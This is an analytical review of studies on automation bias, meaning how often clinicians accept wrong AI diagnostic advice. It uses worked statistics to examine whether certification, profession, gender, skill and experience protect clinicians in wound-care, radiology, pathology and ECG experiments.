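Kücking and colleagues write that physicians "outperformed nurses". Before any adjustment, though, the two professions did almost equally well:

| Comparison | Average false agreement rates | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without and with certificate | 0.458 and 0.291 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Men and women | 0.444 and 0.343 | 0.101 | 0.079 |
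| Nurses and physicians | 0.394 and 0.375 | 0.019 | 0.091 |

The gaps for certified training and gender shrink somewhat after adjustment, but the gap for profession becomes almost five times as large. Before adjustment, the profession gap is 0.019, or about one twentieth of an image.

A gap can grow like this when the group that does better for one reason is at a disadvantage for another. In a regression of this kind, the raw gap is exactly the adjusted gap plus the effect of all the other measured differences between the groups:

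−0.019 = −0.091 + 0.072

Compared with nurses, then, the physicians in this sample must have had other characteristics that raised their predicted rate by 0.072. They may have held fewer certificates, since a certificate goes with less acceptance of wrong advice. Suppose that 85 of the 133 nurses were certified but only five of the 77 physicians, which adds up to the 90 certified participants in the study. Suppose also that physicians accept 0.091 less than nurses with the same certification status, and that nothing else differs. The following rates are invented to fit these conditions:

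| | Certified | Not certified | Average of the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.349 (85 people) | 0.474 (48 people) | 0.394 |
| Physicians | 0.258 (5 people) | 0.383 (72 people) | 0.375 |

The physicians' rate is 0.091 lower than the nurses' in both columns. The two groups' overall averages are still nearly the same, because most of the nurses are in the column with lower rates and almost all of the physicians are in the one with higher rates.

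Kücking and colleagues don't report how many nurses and physicians held a certificate, so readers can't confirm this explanation from the paper. It is plausible because the German wound healing society Initiative Chronische Wunden (ICW) started its certified courses in 2005 as a programme for nurses, and Münter (2016), in *Education in wound care*, reports that more than 30,000 nurses have attended. Physicians can also qualify through their own course, which has the same 56 teaching units of 45 minutes as the basic course for other health professions (Initiative Chronische Wunden, 2024). The 2024 study does not name the certificates it counted, but the group's 2025 study used ICW certification to identify qualified nurses.

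Certificates alone are unlikely to explain all of the 0.072 difference. The invented split is extreme and would give certified participants an average of about 0.34, but the real figure was 0.291. Gender may also have contributed. If 56% of nurses and 21% of physicians were certified, and 70% of nurses and 35% of physicians were women, the two differences together would add 0.071 to the physicians' rate (own arithmetic). These percentages are also invented, but they match the study's totals for certificates and for women. Physicians may also have performed worse on this task at baseline or rated the system more highly.

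The published standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each coefficient, imply that the other five characteristics account for roughly 30% of the variation in who was a physician and who was a nurse (own arithmetic). The two professions must therefore have differed considerably on some of those characteristics, although the standard errors can't be used to identify which.

Going by the raw gap, a hospital whose staff resembled this sample could expect its nurses and physicians to accept wrong advice about equally often. The adjusted gap compares a nurse and a physician with the same certification status, gender, age, baseline performance and opinion of the system, and it depends on which other characteristics the equation includes. Profession had no significant effect on accuracy in a later analysis of 223 clinicians, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy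 in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026).

### How the researchers read their results

Kücking and colleagues interpret the results for baseline performance and certified training together as evidence that knowledge of the field protects clinicians from wrong advice. They call for thorough training and regular review of diagnostic skills. They also cite the results against the fear that decision-support systems will make professional expertise unnecessary, since using these systems safely seems to require it.

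They contrast this with an earlier ECG study in which experts and non-experts both became less accurate when the computer was wrong. The two results are compatible, because certified participants in the wound-care study still agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations. Unless they would have made all of those mistakes without the AI, it misled them too, though less often.

To explain the difference between professions, Kücking and colleagues suggest that physicians may be better equipped to question a recommendation or less inclined to doubt their own diagnosis, and that they may regard AI as subordinate to their expertise. The researchers hadn't expected a difference between men and women, and tentatively suggest that women approach diagnostic decisions differently or are more critical of AI. These explanations are guesses, because the study didn't measure self-confidence or critical attitudes.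 A later conference poster by Busch, Kücking and Hübner, *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, includes physicians but not women in its list of who resists wrong AI advice.

The researchers did not measure trust directly but used perceived benefit as a stand-in for it. They warn that trust in a system's usefulness may keep people from noticing its errors. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how it went. Someone who had agreed with most of the recommendations might well have concluded that the system was useful.

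The 2024 paper's most practical conclusion is that non-specialists, who could gain the most from such a system, are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong. The study supports the claim that they are the most likely to follow wrong advice. But the paper offers no evidence of its own that they could gain the most, because it doesn't report how participants did on the three images with correct advice. Without those results, we also can't tell whether certified clinicians or physicians were better at recognising wrong advice or just followed the AI less in general.

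Kücking and colleagues acknowledge that their setting was artificial. Participants saw only photographs, whereas a clinician at the bedside can examine the patient. Participants also made only one kind of judgement, which the researchers see as an advantage because it kept the difficulty roughly constant, although image quality varied. The researchers also accept that unmeasured characteristics may affect who follows wrong advice, since their equation leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

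## What can mislead a regression of this kind?

The wound-care regression predicts the false agreement rate, which includes mistakes that clinicians would have made without the AI. Maceration is a yes-or-no question, so agreeing with wrong advice is the same as answering wrongly. This makes the false agreement rate the error rate on the three images with wrong advice, with "unsure" counted as half an error. Anything that makes clinicians more accurate will lower the rate, even if it doesn't make them more resistant to advice.

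### Errors the AI did not cause

Kücking and colleagues tested clinicians without AI in 2024, and the results show how large this problem could be. Those with a wound care qualification misjudged 15% of images, and those without one misjudged 27%. If certified and uncertified clinicians in the group's earlier experiment made errors at these rates and ignored the AI completely, their false agreement rates would be 0.15 and 0.27, and a certificate would seem to reduce automation bias by 0.12.

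The actual rates were 0.29 and 0.46, a gap of 0.17. On these figures, about 0.12 of the gap could come from an ordinary difference in skill, leaving 0.05 that could come from greater resistance to wrong advice (own arithmetic). The split is rough because the later test had clearer images, different recruitment and a slightly different definition of qualification.

To separate skill from resistance to wrong advice, researchers need to know how often similar clinicians get the same images wrong without advice. Kücking and colleagues explain that they had no control group because every participant first judged six images unaided. Those answers give a rough idea of each person's skill, but they don't show how hard the three images with wrong advice were. A better design would randomly assign clinicians to see each photograph with right advice, wrong advice or none. Researchers could then test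 whether the gap in error rates between certified and uncertified clinicians is wider with wrong advice than with none.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data from 140 radiologists to compare readings with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. Of the 140, 107 read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it. The other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways, in sessions two weeks apart.

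Radiologists who made larger errors without AI also made larger errors with it, but the size of a radiologist's unaided errors did not reliably predict how much AI helped or harmed her accuracy. If the study had tested radiologists only with AI, skilled radiologists would still have made smaller errors, and a reader could easily have concluded that they handle AI better. The comparison combines accurate and inaccurate AI predictions, so it doesn't show whether skilled radiologists resist the inaccurate ones.

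### Six images are a poor test of skill

The wound-care regression adjusts for baseline performance to remove differences in skill, but a baseline of six images measures skill badly. A clinician who gets 79% of such images right in the long run, the average in the group's later test, will get all six right about one time in four and four or fewer right more than one time in three.

We can estimate how much of the variation in baseline scores is luck of this sort. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the convenient measure because the variances from luck and from real differences add up. If every clinician had a 79% chance of being right on each of six images, luck alone would produce a variance of:

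0.79 × (1 − 0.79) / 6 = 0.028

The paper doesn't give the total variance of the baseline scores, but it follows from the published coefficients. A standardised coefficient is the ordinary coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the predictor and divided by that of the outcome. The group figures imply a standard deviation of 0.242 for the false agreement rate, so:

standard deviation of baseline scores = 0.201 × 0.242 / 0.247 = 0.197

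Squaring this gives a variance of 0.039. Luck therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the variance (0.028/0.039), and real differences in skill account for the rest (own arithmetic).

This estimate depends on the borrowed average of 79%. If the average was 73%, luck would account for more than 80% of the variance in scores. The calculation also assumes that all clinicians are equally skilled. Allowing for differences between them lowers luck's share to about two thirds, and it would fall further if some images were much easier than others. Still, the score is clearly a weak measure. Its reliability, the share of variance that reflects real differences between clinicians, is about 0.3. Psychologists usually want about 0.8, which would take more than 50 images of this kind.

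Adjusting for a measure this noisy leaves much of the confounding in place. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, so they correlate at 0.49 even though neither causes the other. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the correlation. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, only reduces it to 0.33, which is still statistically significant. This false association appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each.

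Recruiting more people makes the problem worse, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value and makes the researcher more certain of an effect that isn't there. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were typically most common when reliability was between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range every association becomes too weak to detect, and above it the adjustment works.

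In the wound-care study, the six-image score is an imperfect measure of true skill. Suppose certified clinicians are 12 percentage points more accurate unaided, and wrong advice adds the same number of errors for everyone. If the regression adjusted for a perfect measure of skill, the coefficient for certification would be zero. Adjusting for the six-image score would remove only about 30% of the 12-point gap, so certification would appear to lower false agreement by about 0.08 (own arithmetic). That is two thirds of the published 0.125 and well inside its confidence interval. The coefficient for profession may also reflect unmeasured skill, although the paper doesn't report whether nurses or physicians were better at judging maceration.

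The coefficient for baseline performance, −0.247, also doesn't establish that skilled clinicians are harder to mislead. If wrong advice adds the same number of errors for everyone, a clinician who is ten points more accurate without advice is still ten points more accurate with it. A perfect measure of skill would then have a coefficient of −1, and a measure with a reliability of 0.3 would have one of about −0.3. The published value is close to that, so it fits the idea that skilled clinicians make fewer mistakes in general and are no harder to mislead, though the data can't rule out that they are also harder to mislead.

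Subtracting each clinician's accuracy with advice from their baseline accuracy, to see who lost the most, is a possible remedy but creates a new error. Some people with high baseline scores were lucky and will do worse next time whatever the AI does. With the reliability estimated here, clinicians whose baseline accuracy was 10 points higher would appear to lose 7 more points on average when given advice, even if the advice had no effect on anyone (own arithmetic).

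Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with their radiologists. When they measured unaided error and the benefit from AI on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error came with about 0.31 points more benefit, a highly significant association that they call "hallucinated". It was no longer significant when they measured the two on separate cases, a method called split sampling, and corrected for the shrinkage that noise causes. The wound-care researchers could have used three of their six unaided images for each measurement, but their measure of skill would then have been even noisier.

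### Three images per clinician

With three answers per person, the outcome has only seven possible values. Ordinary linear regression was designed for outcomes that vary smoothly, and it can predict impossible values such as an acceptance rate below zero. Here the published equation gives only possible rates, between about 0.08 and 0.78 across all combinations of the characteristics (own arithmetic, ignoring age). Kücking and colleagues also checked that the prediction errors were roughly normally distributed and about equally large across the range.

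The equation assumes that each characteristic changes the rate by the same amount for everyone. A certificate lowers the predicted rate by 12.5 percentage points whether a clinician would otherwise accept 60% of wrong advice or 15%. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, assumes a constant odds ratio instead. An odds ratio of 0.5 lowers acceptance from 50% to 33%, but from 10% to only about 5%. This is often more realistic, since someone who rarely accepts wrong advice has little room to improve. In the wound-care data, the choice of model probably makes little difference to which characteristics look important.

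More seriously, averaging the three answers discards information about which photograph a clinician got wrong. Suppose one of the wounds has a feature that certified courses teach people to recognise. If certified clinicians did 38 points better on that photograph and no better on the other two, their average advantage would be about 0.125, or 12.5 points. A regression on averages can't distinguish this from the same advantage on every photograph. Its confidence intervals reflect how the results might change with other clinicians, but not with other wounds.

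A mixed logistic model uses each decision separately:

log-odds of accepting = constant + characteristics of the clinician + person term + image term

The person term allows a clinician to accept more or less advice than her characteristics predict, and the image term allows some photographs to mislead everyone more than others do. The model handles only yes-or-no decisions, so researchers must either drop "unsure" answers or count each one as a yes or a no. The model also can't make up for a shortage of images, since three photographs show very little about how much wounds vary.

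The person term matters because answers from the same clinician resemble each other. If they correlate at 0.2, for example, six answers from one person provide only as much information about her group as one answer each from three people (own arithmetic). A model that treats all decisions as independent will therefore produce margins of error that are too narrow for differences between nurses and physicians or between men and women. Yu and colleagues instead kept a linear regression and widened its margins of error to allow for similarities among decisions by the same radiologist and among decisions on the same patient.

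### Effects that cancel out

In 2026, Kücking and colleagues published a mixed model of individual decisions. After a first phase without AI, 223 physicians and nurses each made six decisions with AI advice, 1,338 in total. The outcome was whether the diagnosis was correct, and the model pooled decisions made with right and wrong advice. An odds ratio above 1 means better odds of a correct diagnosis. The p-value is the probability of an odds ratio at least as far from 1 as the one observed if there were no real association.

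| Factor | Odds ratio for a correct diagnosis | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rather than incorrect advice | 10.0 | below 0.001 |
| High baseline performance | 2.44 | 0.019 |
| Longer work experience | 1.89 | 0.018 |
| Female gender | 1.55 | 0.008 |
| Relevant formal qualification | 1.40 | 0.049 |

Trust in AI, profession, age and healthcare sector had no significant effect. The result for qualification is only just significant, since its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 2.0 (own arithmetic).

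Kücking and colleagues describe clinicians as "ten times more likely" to decide correctly with correct advice, but 10 is an odds ratio. If clinicians were right 60% of the time with wrong advice, an odds ratio of 10 would mean they were right 94% of the time with correct advice, which is about 1.6 times as likely. That is still a very large effect. If nobody had followed the advice and the images were equally hard, the odds ratio would have been about 1, so the AI almost certainly influenced many of these clinicians. But no comparison of correct with wrong advice can show how much of the difference was harm from the wrong advice. Kücking and colleagues found the overall effect of introducing AI "equivocal" compared with baseline.

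The result for trust seems to contradict the 2024 study, in which perceived benefit, the stand-in for trust, went with accepting more wrong advice. Both results can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half the advice is right, half is wrong, and clinicians with high trust accept 10 percentage points more of both:

| | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Correct overall |
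|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| High trust | 95% | 55% | 75% |

Trusting clinicians accept 45% of the wrong recommendations and the others accept 35%. A study that used only wrong advice would detect this difference. In a model of overall accuracy, trust has an odds ratio of exactly 1, because the gain with right advice cancels the loss with wrong advice. The model would show these opposite effects only if it included an interaction between trust and the correctness of the advice. If the outcome were acceptance instead of accuracy, the model would not need the interaction, because trust raises acceptance by 10 points whether the advice is right or wrong.

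The abstract of the 2026 paper mentions no interaction of this kind. If the model didn't include one, its null result for trust is consistent with the 2024 finding, but also with trust having no effect on either kind of advice. The model could miss a difference between professions in the same way. If physicians follow the AI less often than nurses do, whether it is right or wrong, they will avoid more of its errors but benefit less from its correct advice, and their overall accuracy may be no different.

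An interaction would also help to interpret the significant factors. Women had better odds of a correct diagnosis overall, but this could be because they rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or both. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, very experienced readers were about 3 points more accurate than inexperienced ones when the AI was right and 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 12 of the 50 mammograms, so the average advantage was about 8 points (own arithmetic), which is too high for the cases where the AI was right and too low for the others.

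The 2026 results may also not be independent of those from 2024, because the 223 clinicians may include some or all of the earlier 210. The abstract doesn't include this information, but the similar numbers and the six decisions per person make a large overlap plausible. If the samples do overlap, the results for baseline performance, qualification and gender come partly from the same data analysed twice, and their agreement adds less support than a new sample would.

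### Volunteers and causes

Both wound-care experiments with available recruitment details relied on volunteers, and the mix of volunteers changed with how they were recruited. Women made up 57% of participants in the 2024 study and 79% in the later test without AI. The researchers advertised in the same number of German hospitals both times, but for the later test they also recruited at a wound care congress and through a professional association.

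The decision to take part in a study can distort a regression when it depends on several characteristics at once. An unusual mix of participants alone doesn't, because a regression compares people within the sample. Suppose half of all clinicians are certified, half are enthusiastic about AI, and the two are unrelated. If everyone who is certified, enthusiastic or both volunteers, and no one else does, all of the uncertified volunteers will be enthusiasts, but only half of the certified ones will be. Certified clinicians would then seem more sceptical of AI, although certification is unrelated to scepticism among clinicians in general.

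Real recruitment is less clear-cut. Adjusting for perceived benefit would remove some of this distortion from the 2024 regression, but not the part that the benefit questions fail to capture. Dropout could cause a similar problem, for instance if uncertified clinicians who found the images difficult were especially likely to give up.

Even in a representative sample, the coefficients would describe differences between people, not what happens when someone changes. Kücking and colleagues wrote in 2024 that certified training and the other protective characteristics "significantly reduced false agreement rates". On their later poster, Busch and colleagues call professional qualification "the strongest safeguard". Both phrases imply that qualifying people would make them more resistant to wrong AI advice. But nurses who sign up for a wound care course may already be more careful than their colleagues,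 and they may see more chronic wounds afterwards.

It is also doubtful that certification is the strongest predictor. In the 2024 regression, it had the largest standardised coefficient, but only by a small margin. In the 2026 model, qualification had the smallest odds ratio of the significant characteristics, but the factors' scales may not be comparable. Researchers could measure the course's effect by randomly offering places to some of the clinicians who apply and testing them alongside those still on the waiting list.

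## Do diagnostic skill and experience protect against wrong advice?

Skill is how accurately a clinician diagnoses a particular kind of case without AI, and experience is how long she has been doing it. Someone can read ECGs for twenty years without improving much, especially if she rarely finds out which ones she misread. Most researchers still use years or rank as a proxy for skill, but Kücking and colleagues measured it directly, if crudely.

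In studies that analyze wrong advice separately from correct advice, less experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice more often. There is much less evidence that skilled clinicians, meaning those who score better without AI, are harder to mislead. In a large study of radiologists, neither skill nor experience reliably predicted how much AI helped.

### Experience and reliance among pathologists

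In a pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues tested whether experienced people rely less on AI. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, two were residents and one was a non-physician who worked with pathology samples. Each judged the same 20 tissue images, first without AI and then with it. The advice came from a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. Participants had only ten seconds each for half the images in each round.

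An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided decisions, participants moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. They abandoned a correct estimate in 38 of these decisions and corrected a wrong one in 29.

By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the estimates became more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can be true because most improvements don't move an estimate across the threshold. A pathologist who changes an estimate from 80% to 70% when the true figure is 65% has become more accurate, but the sample is suitable for sequencing under either estimate.

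*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, describes the participants as "largely unwilling" to adopt recommendations that contradicted their own judgement. That may be right, but 67 switches are few only if the AI contradicted the participants often, and the paper doesn't report how often it did.

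The 38 overturned estimates are too few for a comparison by experience. If everyone had overturned the same number, the two participants with less than five years' experience would account for about three of them. The analysis of experience instead covers reliance on all advice, right and wrong. It uses the variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = 0.51 − 0.06 × experience − 0.03 × unaided confidence + 0.08 × aided confidence

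Experience is coded as 0 for under 5 years, 1 for 5 to 10, 2 for 10 to 15 and 3 for more than 15. Confidence is rated from 0 (not at all confident) to 4 (completely confident). Predicted reliance is therefore 0.51 for someone with under 5 years' experience and no confidence in either round. Each step up in experience lowers the prediction by 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09).

For participants with average confidence, the equation predicts a reliance of 0.59 after five to ten years in the field and 0.47 after more than 15 (calculated here from the equation). Even the most experienced people therefore gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. One step of experience lowers reliance by about as much as the ten-second limit raised it (from 0.48 to 0.54 on average). The result is weak evidence about beginners, since 15 of the 28 participants had more than 15 years' experience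 and only two had under five.

Lower reliance also doesn't show that a pathologist is better at resisting wrong advice. In a separate analysis, participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. An accurate pathologist's first estimate will more often be closer to the truth than the AI's, so her average reliance will be lower even if she responds to good and bad advice exactly as her colleagues do.

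This would explain the whole effect of experience only if each step in experience raised the share of images on which the pathologist beats the AI by about 14 percentage points (0.06 divided by the difference of 0.44, own calculation). That seems too large, so it probably explains only part of the effect. The equation doesn't include unaided accuracy, which would have helped separate skill from experience.

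The contrast between 0.74 and 0.30 probably exaggerates how well participants told good advice from bad. Sometimes the AI is closer to the truth only because the pathologist's first estimate was unusually poor. Her second estimate, two weeks later, would probably be better even without the advice, and would then tend to be nearer the AI's.

Experienced pathologists may also have lower reliance scores because practice has made their estimates more consistent, whatever they think of the AI. Suppose the AI's estimate is 60% and two pathologists ignore it. One estimates 40% in the first round and 44% in the second, so her reliance score is 4/(16 + 4) = 0.2. The other goes from 40% to 50%, so hers is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. A control group that made both estimates without AI would show how much of the difference in scores comes from consistency.

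### Wrong suggestions and the missing unaided reading

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that Sánchez reviews, looked at wrong advice separately. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram was shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

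According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the three experience groups were small and unequal:

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Correct with right suggestions | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
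| Correct with wrong suggestions | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which the AI gave a wrong suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly each group's ratings leaned towards the AI's suggestion when it suggested too high a category. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced group scored significantly higher than both other groups.

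Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, so we don't know how hard the 12 mammograms were for each group. If both the inexperienced and the very experienced would have got 70% of them right alone, then the inexperienced kept only about 28% of their correct ratings (19.8/70) and the very experienced kept 65%. In that case, experience protected the very experienced considerably.

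Suppose instead that the inexperienced readers would have got only 30% right alone. Then both groups would have kept about two thirds of their correct ratings when the suggestions were wrong (own arithmetic, ignoring any wrong ratings that readers corrected). The entire gap between the groups would come from skill that the very experienced had before they saw any advice. The similar scores with right suggestions don't rule this out, because a weak reader who follows correct suggestions will also score well.

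*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, on brain scans from 20 patients, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where a small artery begins. The researchers counted how often readers rated these cases as unremarkable:

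| | Without AI | With a false alarm from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Experienced and inexperienced readers did almost equally well on these cases without AI, so unaided skill on them can't explain why the inexperienced readers did so much worse with it. This is the clearest sign in these studies that experience itself can protect. Experienced readers may have seen enough harmless variants to recognise one when the AI marks it, even though they don't clear more of these cases when reading alone. But judging by the counts, there were probably only three readers per group, so one unusually trusting beginner could account for much of the difference.

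*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation where radiology residents assessed breast images with risk estimates from a language model. For malignant cases, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, were about as accurate with misleading estimates as with correct ones. Some of the difference between the groups was probably due to ordinary skill at reading images, because early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases even when the AI was right.

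Advanced residents did slightly better with misleading estimates on two measures, which the paper attributes to chance. On one of them, accuracy rose from 88% to 92%. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 decisions per group, so the rise would amount to one decision (own arithmetic). The simulation also can't separate the effect of years of training from that of the breast imaging rotation, because the advanced residents had more of both.

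### The electrocardiogram results are less clear

Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed 9,000 ECG readings by doctors training in cardiology or other specialties. When the computer's diagnosis was wrong, accuracy dropped by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. Bond and colleagues conclude that wrong computer diagnoses affect less expert physicians more, though accuracy fell substantially in both groups.

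A second paper, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues), appears to describe the same 9,000 readings, so the two papers should count as one study. The participants were 15 junior cardiology trainees and 15 from other fields at a hospital in Brno. Each read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart: once with no computer diagnosis, once with one diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and once with four diagnoses to choose from.

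Cardiology trainees agreed with 30.7% of the wrong diagnoses and non-cardiology trainees with 42.3%. For right diagnoses, the rates were 89.6% and 87.5%. The cardiology trainees seem to have rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. The rates for wrong diagnoses include errors that the trainees would have made alone. Compared with the round without advice, accuracy changed more among non-cardiology trainees than among cardiology trainees.

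The difference in agreement with wrong diagnoses wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). Each person judged 50 wrong diagnoses, compared with three in the wound-care study, so the individual rates are fairly precise. But each group had only 15 people, whose rates evidently varied a lot. If the 1,500 decisions had come from 1,500 different people, the same gap would have had a p-value far below 0.001 (own arithmetic). The trainees in other fields may well be easier to mislead, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

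Novotny and colleagues also estimated an odds ratio of 1.01 for a correct reading per month of experience, which they describe as only slightly better odds. Compounded, though, that is about 1.13 over a year and 1.43 over three years (own arithmetic). The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the published ratio has only two decimal places. The ratio also covers accuracy across all three rounds, so it doesn't show whether more experienced trainees are better at resisting wrong diagnoses.

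### Confidence is a poor guide

Experience may protect clinicians partly by making them more confident, as Lee and Moray's trade-off between trust and self-confidence would predict. The mammography results fit this. Inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own at two, and they were less confident in their ratings of the mammograms than the other groups. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this may have made them more vulnerable. However, the less confident radiologists were also the less skilled ones, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

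The pathology equation includes confidence directly. The coefficient for unaided confidence is −0.03, which is borderline (p = 0.050, interval −0.07 to 0.00). The coefficient for aided confidence is 0.08, and its interval (0.04 to 0.12) excludes zero. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that confidence in one's own judgement reduces dependence on the AI.

The equation doesn't really support that conclusion. The −0.03 is the difference in predicted reliance between decisions that are one point apart in unaided confidence but have the same aided confidence. A generally confident pathologist would presumably give higher ratings in both rounds. If she is one point more confident each time, her predicted reliance is 0.05 higher (−0.03 for unaided confidence plus 0.08 for aided confidence, own arithmetic).

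A rise in confidence from the unaided round to the aided one is also associated with more reliance. If two pathologists both rate their aided confidence at 3, but the first had rated her unaided confidence at 3 and the second at 1, the equation predicts 0.06 more reliance for the second. The advice may have caused that rise in confidence, so an equation with only the unaided rating would be a fairer test of whether confidence protects against wrong advice.

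In the ECG experiment, confidence was also only weakly correlated with being right. Cardiology trainees were more confident than the others both when they were right and when they made errors that could have led to dangerous treatment. Clinicians this confident may reject the computer's wrong advice but also stick with their own wrong diagnoses.

Wrong advice lowers confidence even in people who reject it. Cardiology trainees who read an ECG correctly had an average confidence of 8.4 out of ten when the computer's diagnosis was also correct and 7.8 when it was wrong. For other trainees, the averages were 7.5 and 7.1. Bond and colleagues found that wrong diagnoses also weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, so a clinician's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether she is right when the advice is wrong.

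They then used each reader's confidence, age, experience and field of training to predict which readings would be correct. Their best model was right 64.7% of the time, about 6.6 percentage points better than always predicting the more common outcome. The result suggests that a hospital couldn't use characteristics like these to pick out the readings that need a second look, though the model predicted accuracy in general rather than resistance to wrong advice.

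### Experience did not predict the benefit from AI

The strongest evidence against an effect of experience comes from the 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Yu and colleagues measured the benefit from AI as the fall in each radiologist's average error, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results ranged from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 1.3.

Yu and colleagues then asked whether a radiologist's background predicted this. They had survey answers from 136 participants on whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging or had used AI tools before. None of these characteristics reliably predicted the benefit, separately or together. The results were the same when the researchers measured how well radiologists distinguished patients with a condition from those without it.

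The researchers also split the radiologists by their actual results to judge how well a perfect predictor could have done. After an adjustment for chance variation, the half that benefited more gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36. When they split the radiologists by the three background characteristics instead, the half predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points and the other half gained 0.09.

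This rules out background as the explanation for most of the variation, but background could still explain some of it. Each of the two gains has a confidence interval of about ±0.3 points. If the two estimates are independent, the study could have missed a difference of up to roughly 0.4 points, about half the difference a perfect predictor would have produced (own arithmetic).

The radiologists' measured skill was no better a predictor. Skill also made little difference in Campagner and colleagues' endoscopy data, where the less accurate half of the participants gave up their correct diagnoses about as often as the more accurate half.

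### Why the results differ

The studies measured different outcomes in different groups of clinicians:

| Task | Experience of the clinicians | Unaided comparison | Wrong advice analysed separately | Result for the less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Averages of 5 months to 11 years | No | Yes | More errors |
| Brain aneurysms | Inexperienced to very experienced | Yes | Yes | Larger shift towards false alarms |
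| ECGs | Junior trainees in cardiology and other fields | Yes | Yes | More agreement outside cardiology, not significant |
| Tumour cells | Mostly over five years | Yes | Not by experience | More reliance on all advice |
| Chest X-rays | Six years or less, or more than six | Yes | Not by experience | No clear difference in benefit |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. The three studies that analyse wrong advice by experience all suggest that it misleads less experienced or less specialised clinicians more, though the evidence for ECGs is weak. The chest X-ray study compares the overall benefit from AI, in which less harm from bad advice can be offset by less help from good advice. Yu and colleagues found that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate overall, but their comparison by experience combines accurate and inaccurate predictions.

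Yu and colleagues criticise earlier work for measuring how much AI changes clinicians' answers rather than whether it makes them more accurate. That criticism applies to the pathology result on experience, and Rosbach and colleagues themselves note that experienced people may underuse accurate advice.

The studies also cover different ranges of experience. The least experienced readers in the mammography study had five months of practice, while the chest X-ray study compares radiologists with more or less than six years. Both results could be right if experience protects clinicians a great deal in their first few years and very little after that. In the otitis study, however, the overturn rate fell gradually with each step in experience.

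In everyday practice, protection against wrong advice may not keep increasing with experience. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covers 159,630 ECGs from routine care. Physicians changed about 30% of the computer's reports. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, but those with more than 36 years changed only 28.4%. The paper describes this as an increasing trend, but the most experienced group doesn't fit it. A higher rate of changes also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because some of the reports they changed may have been right.

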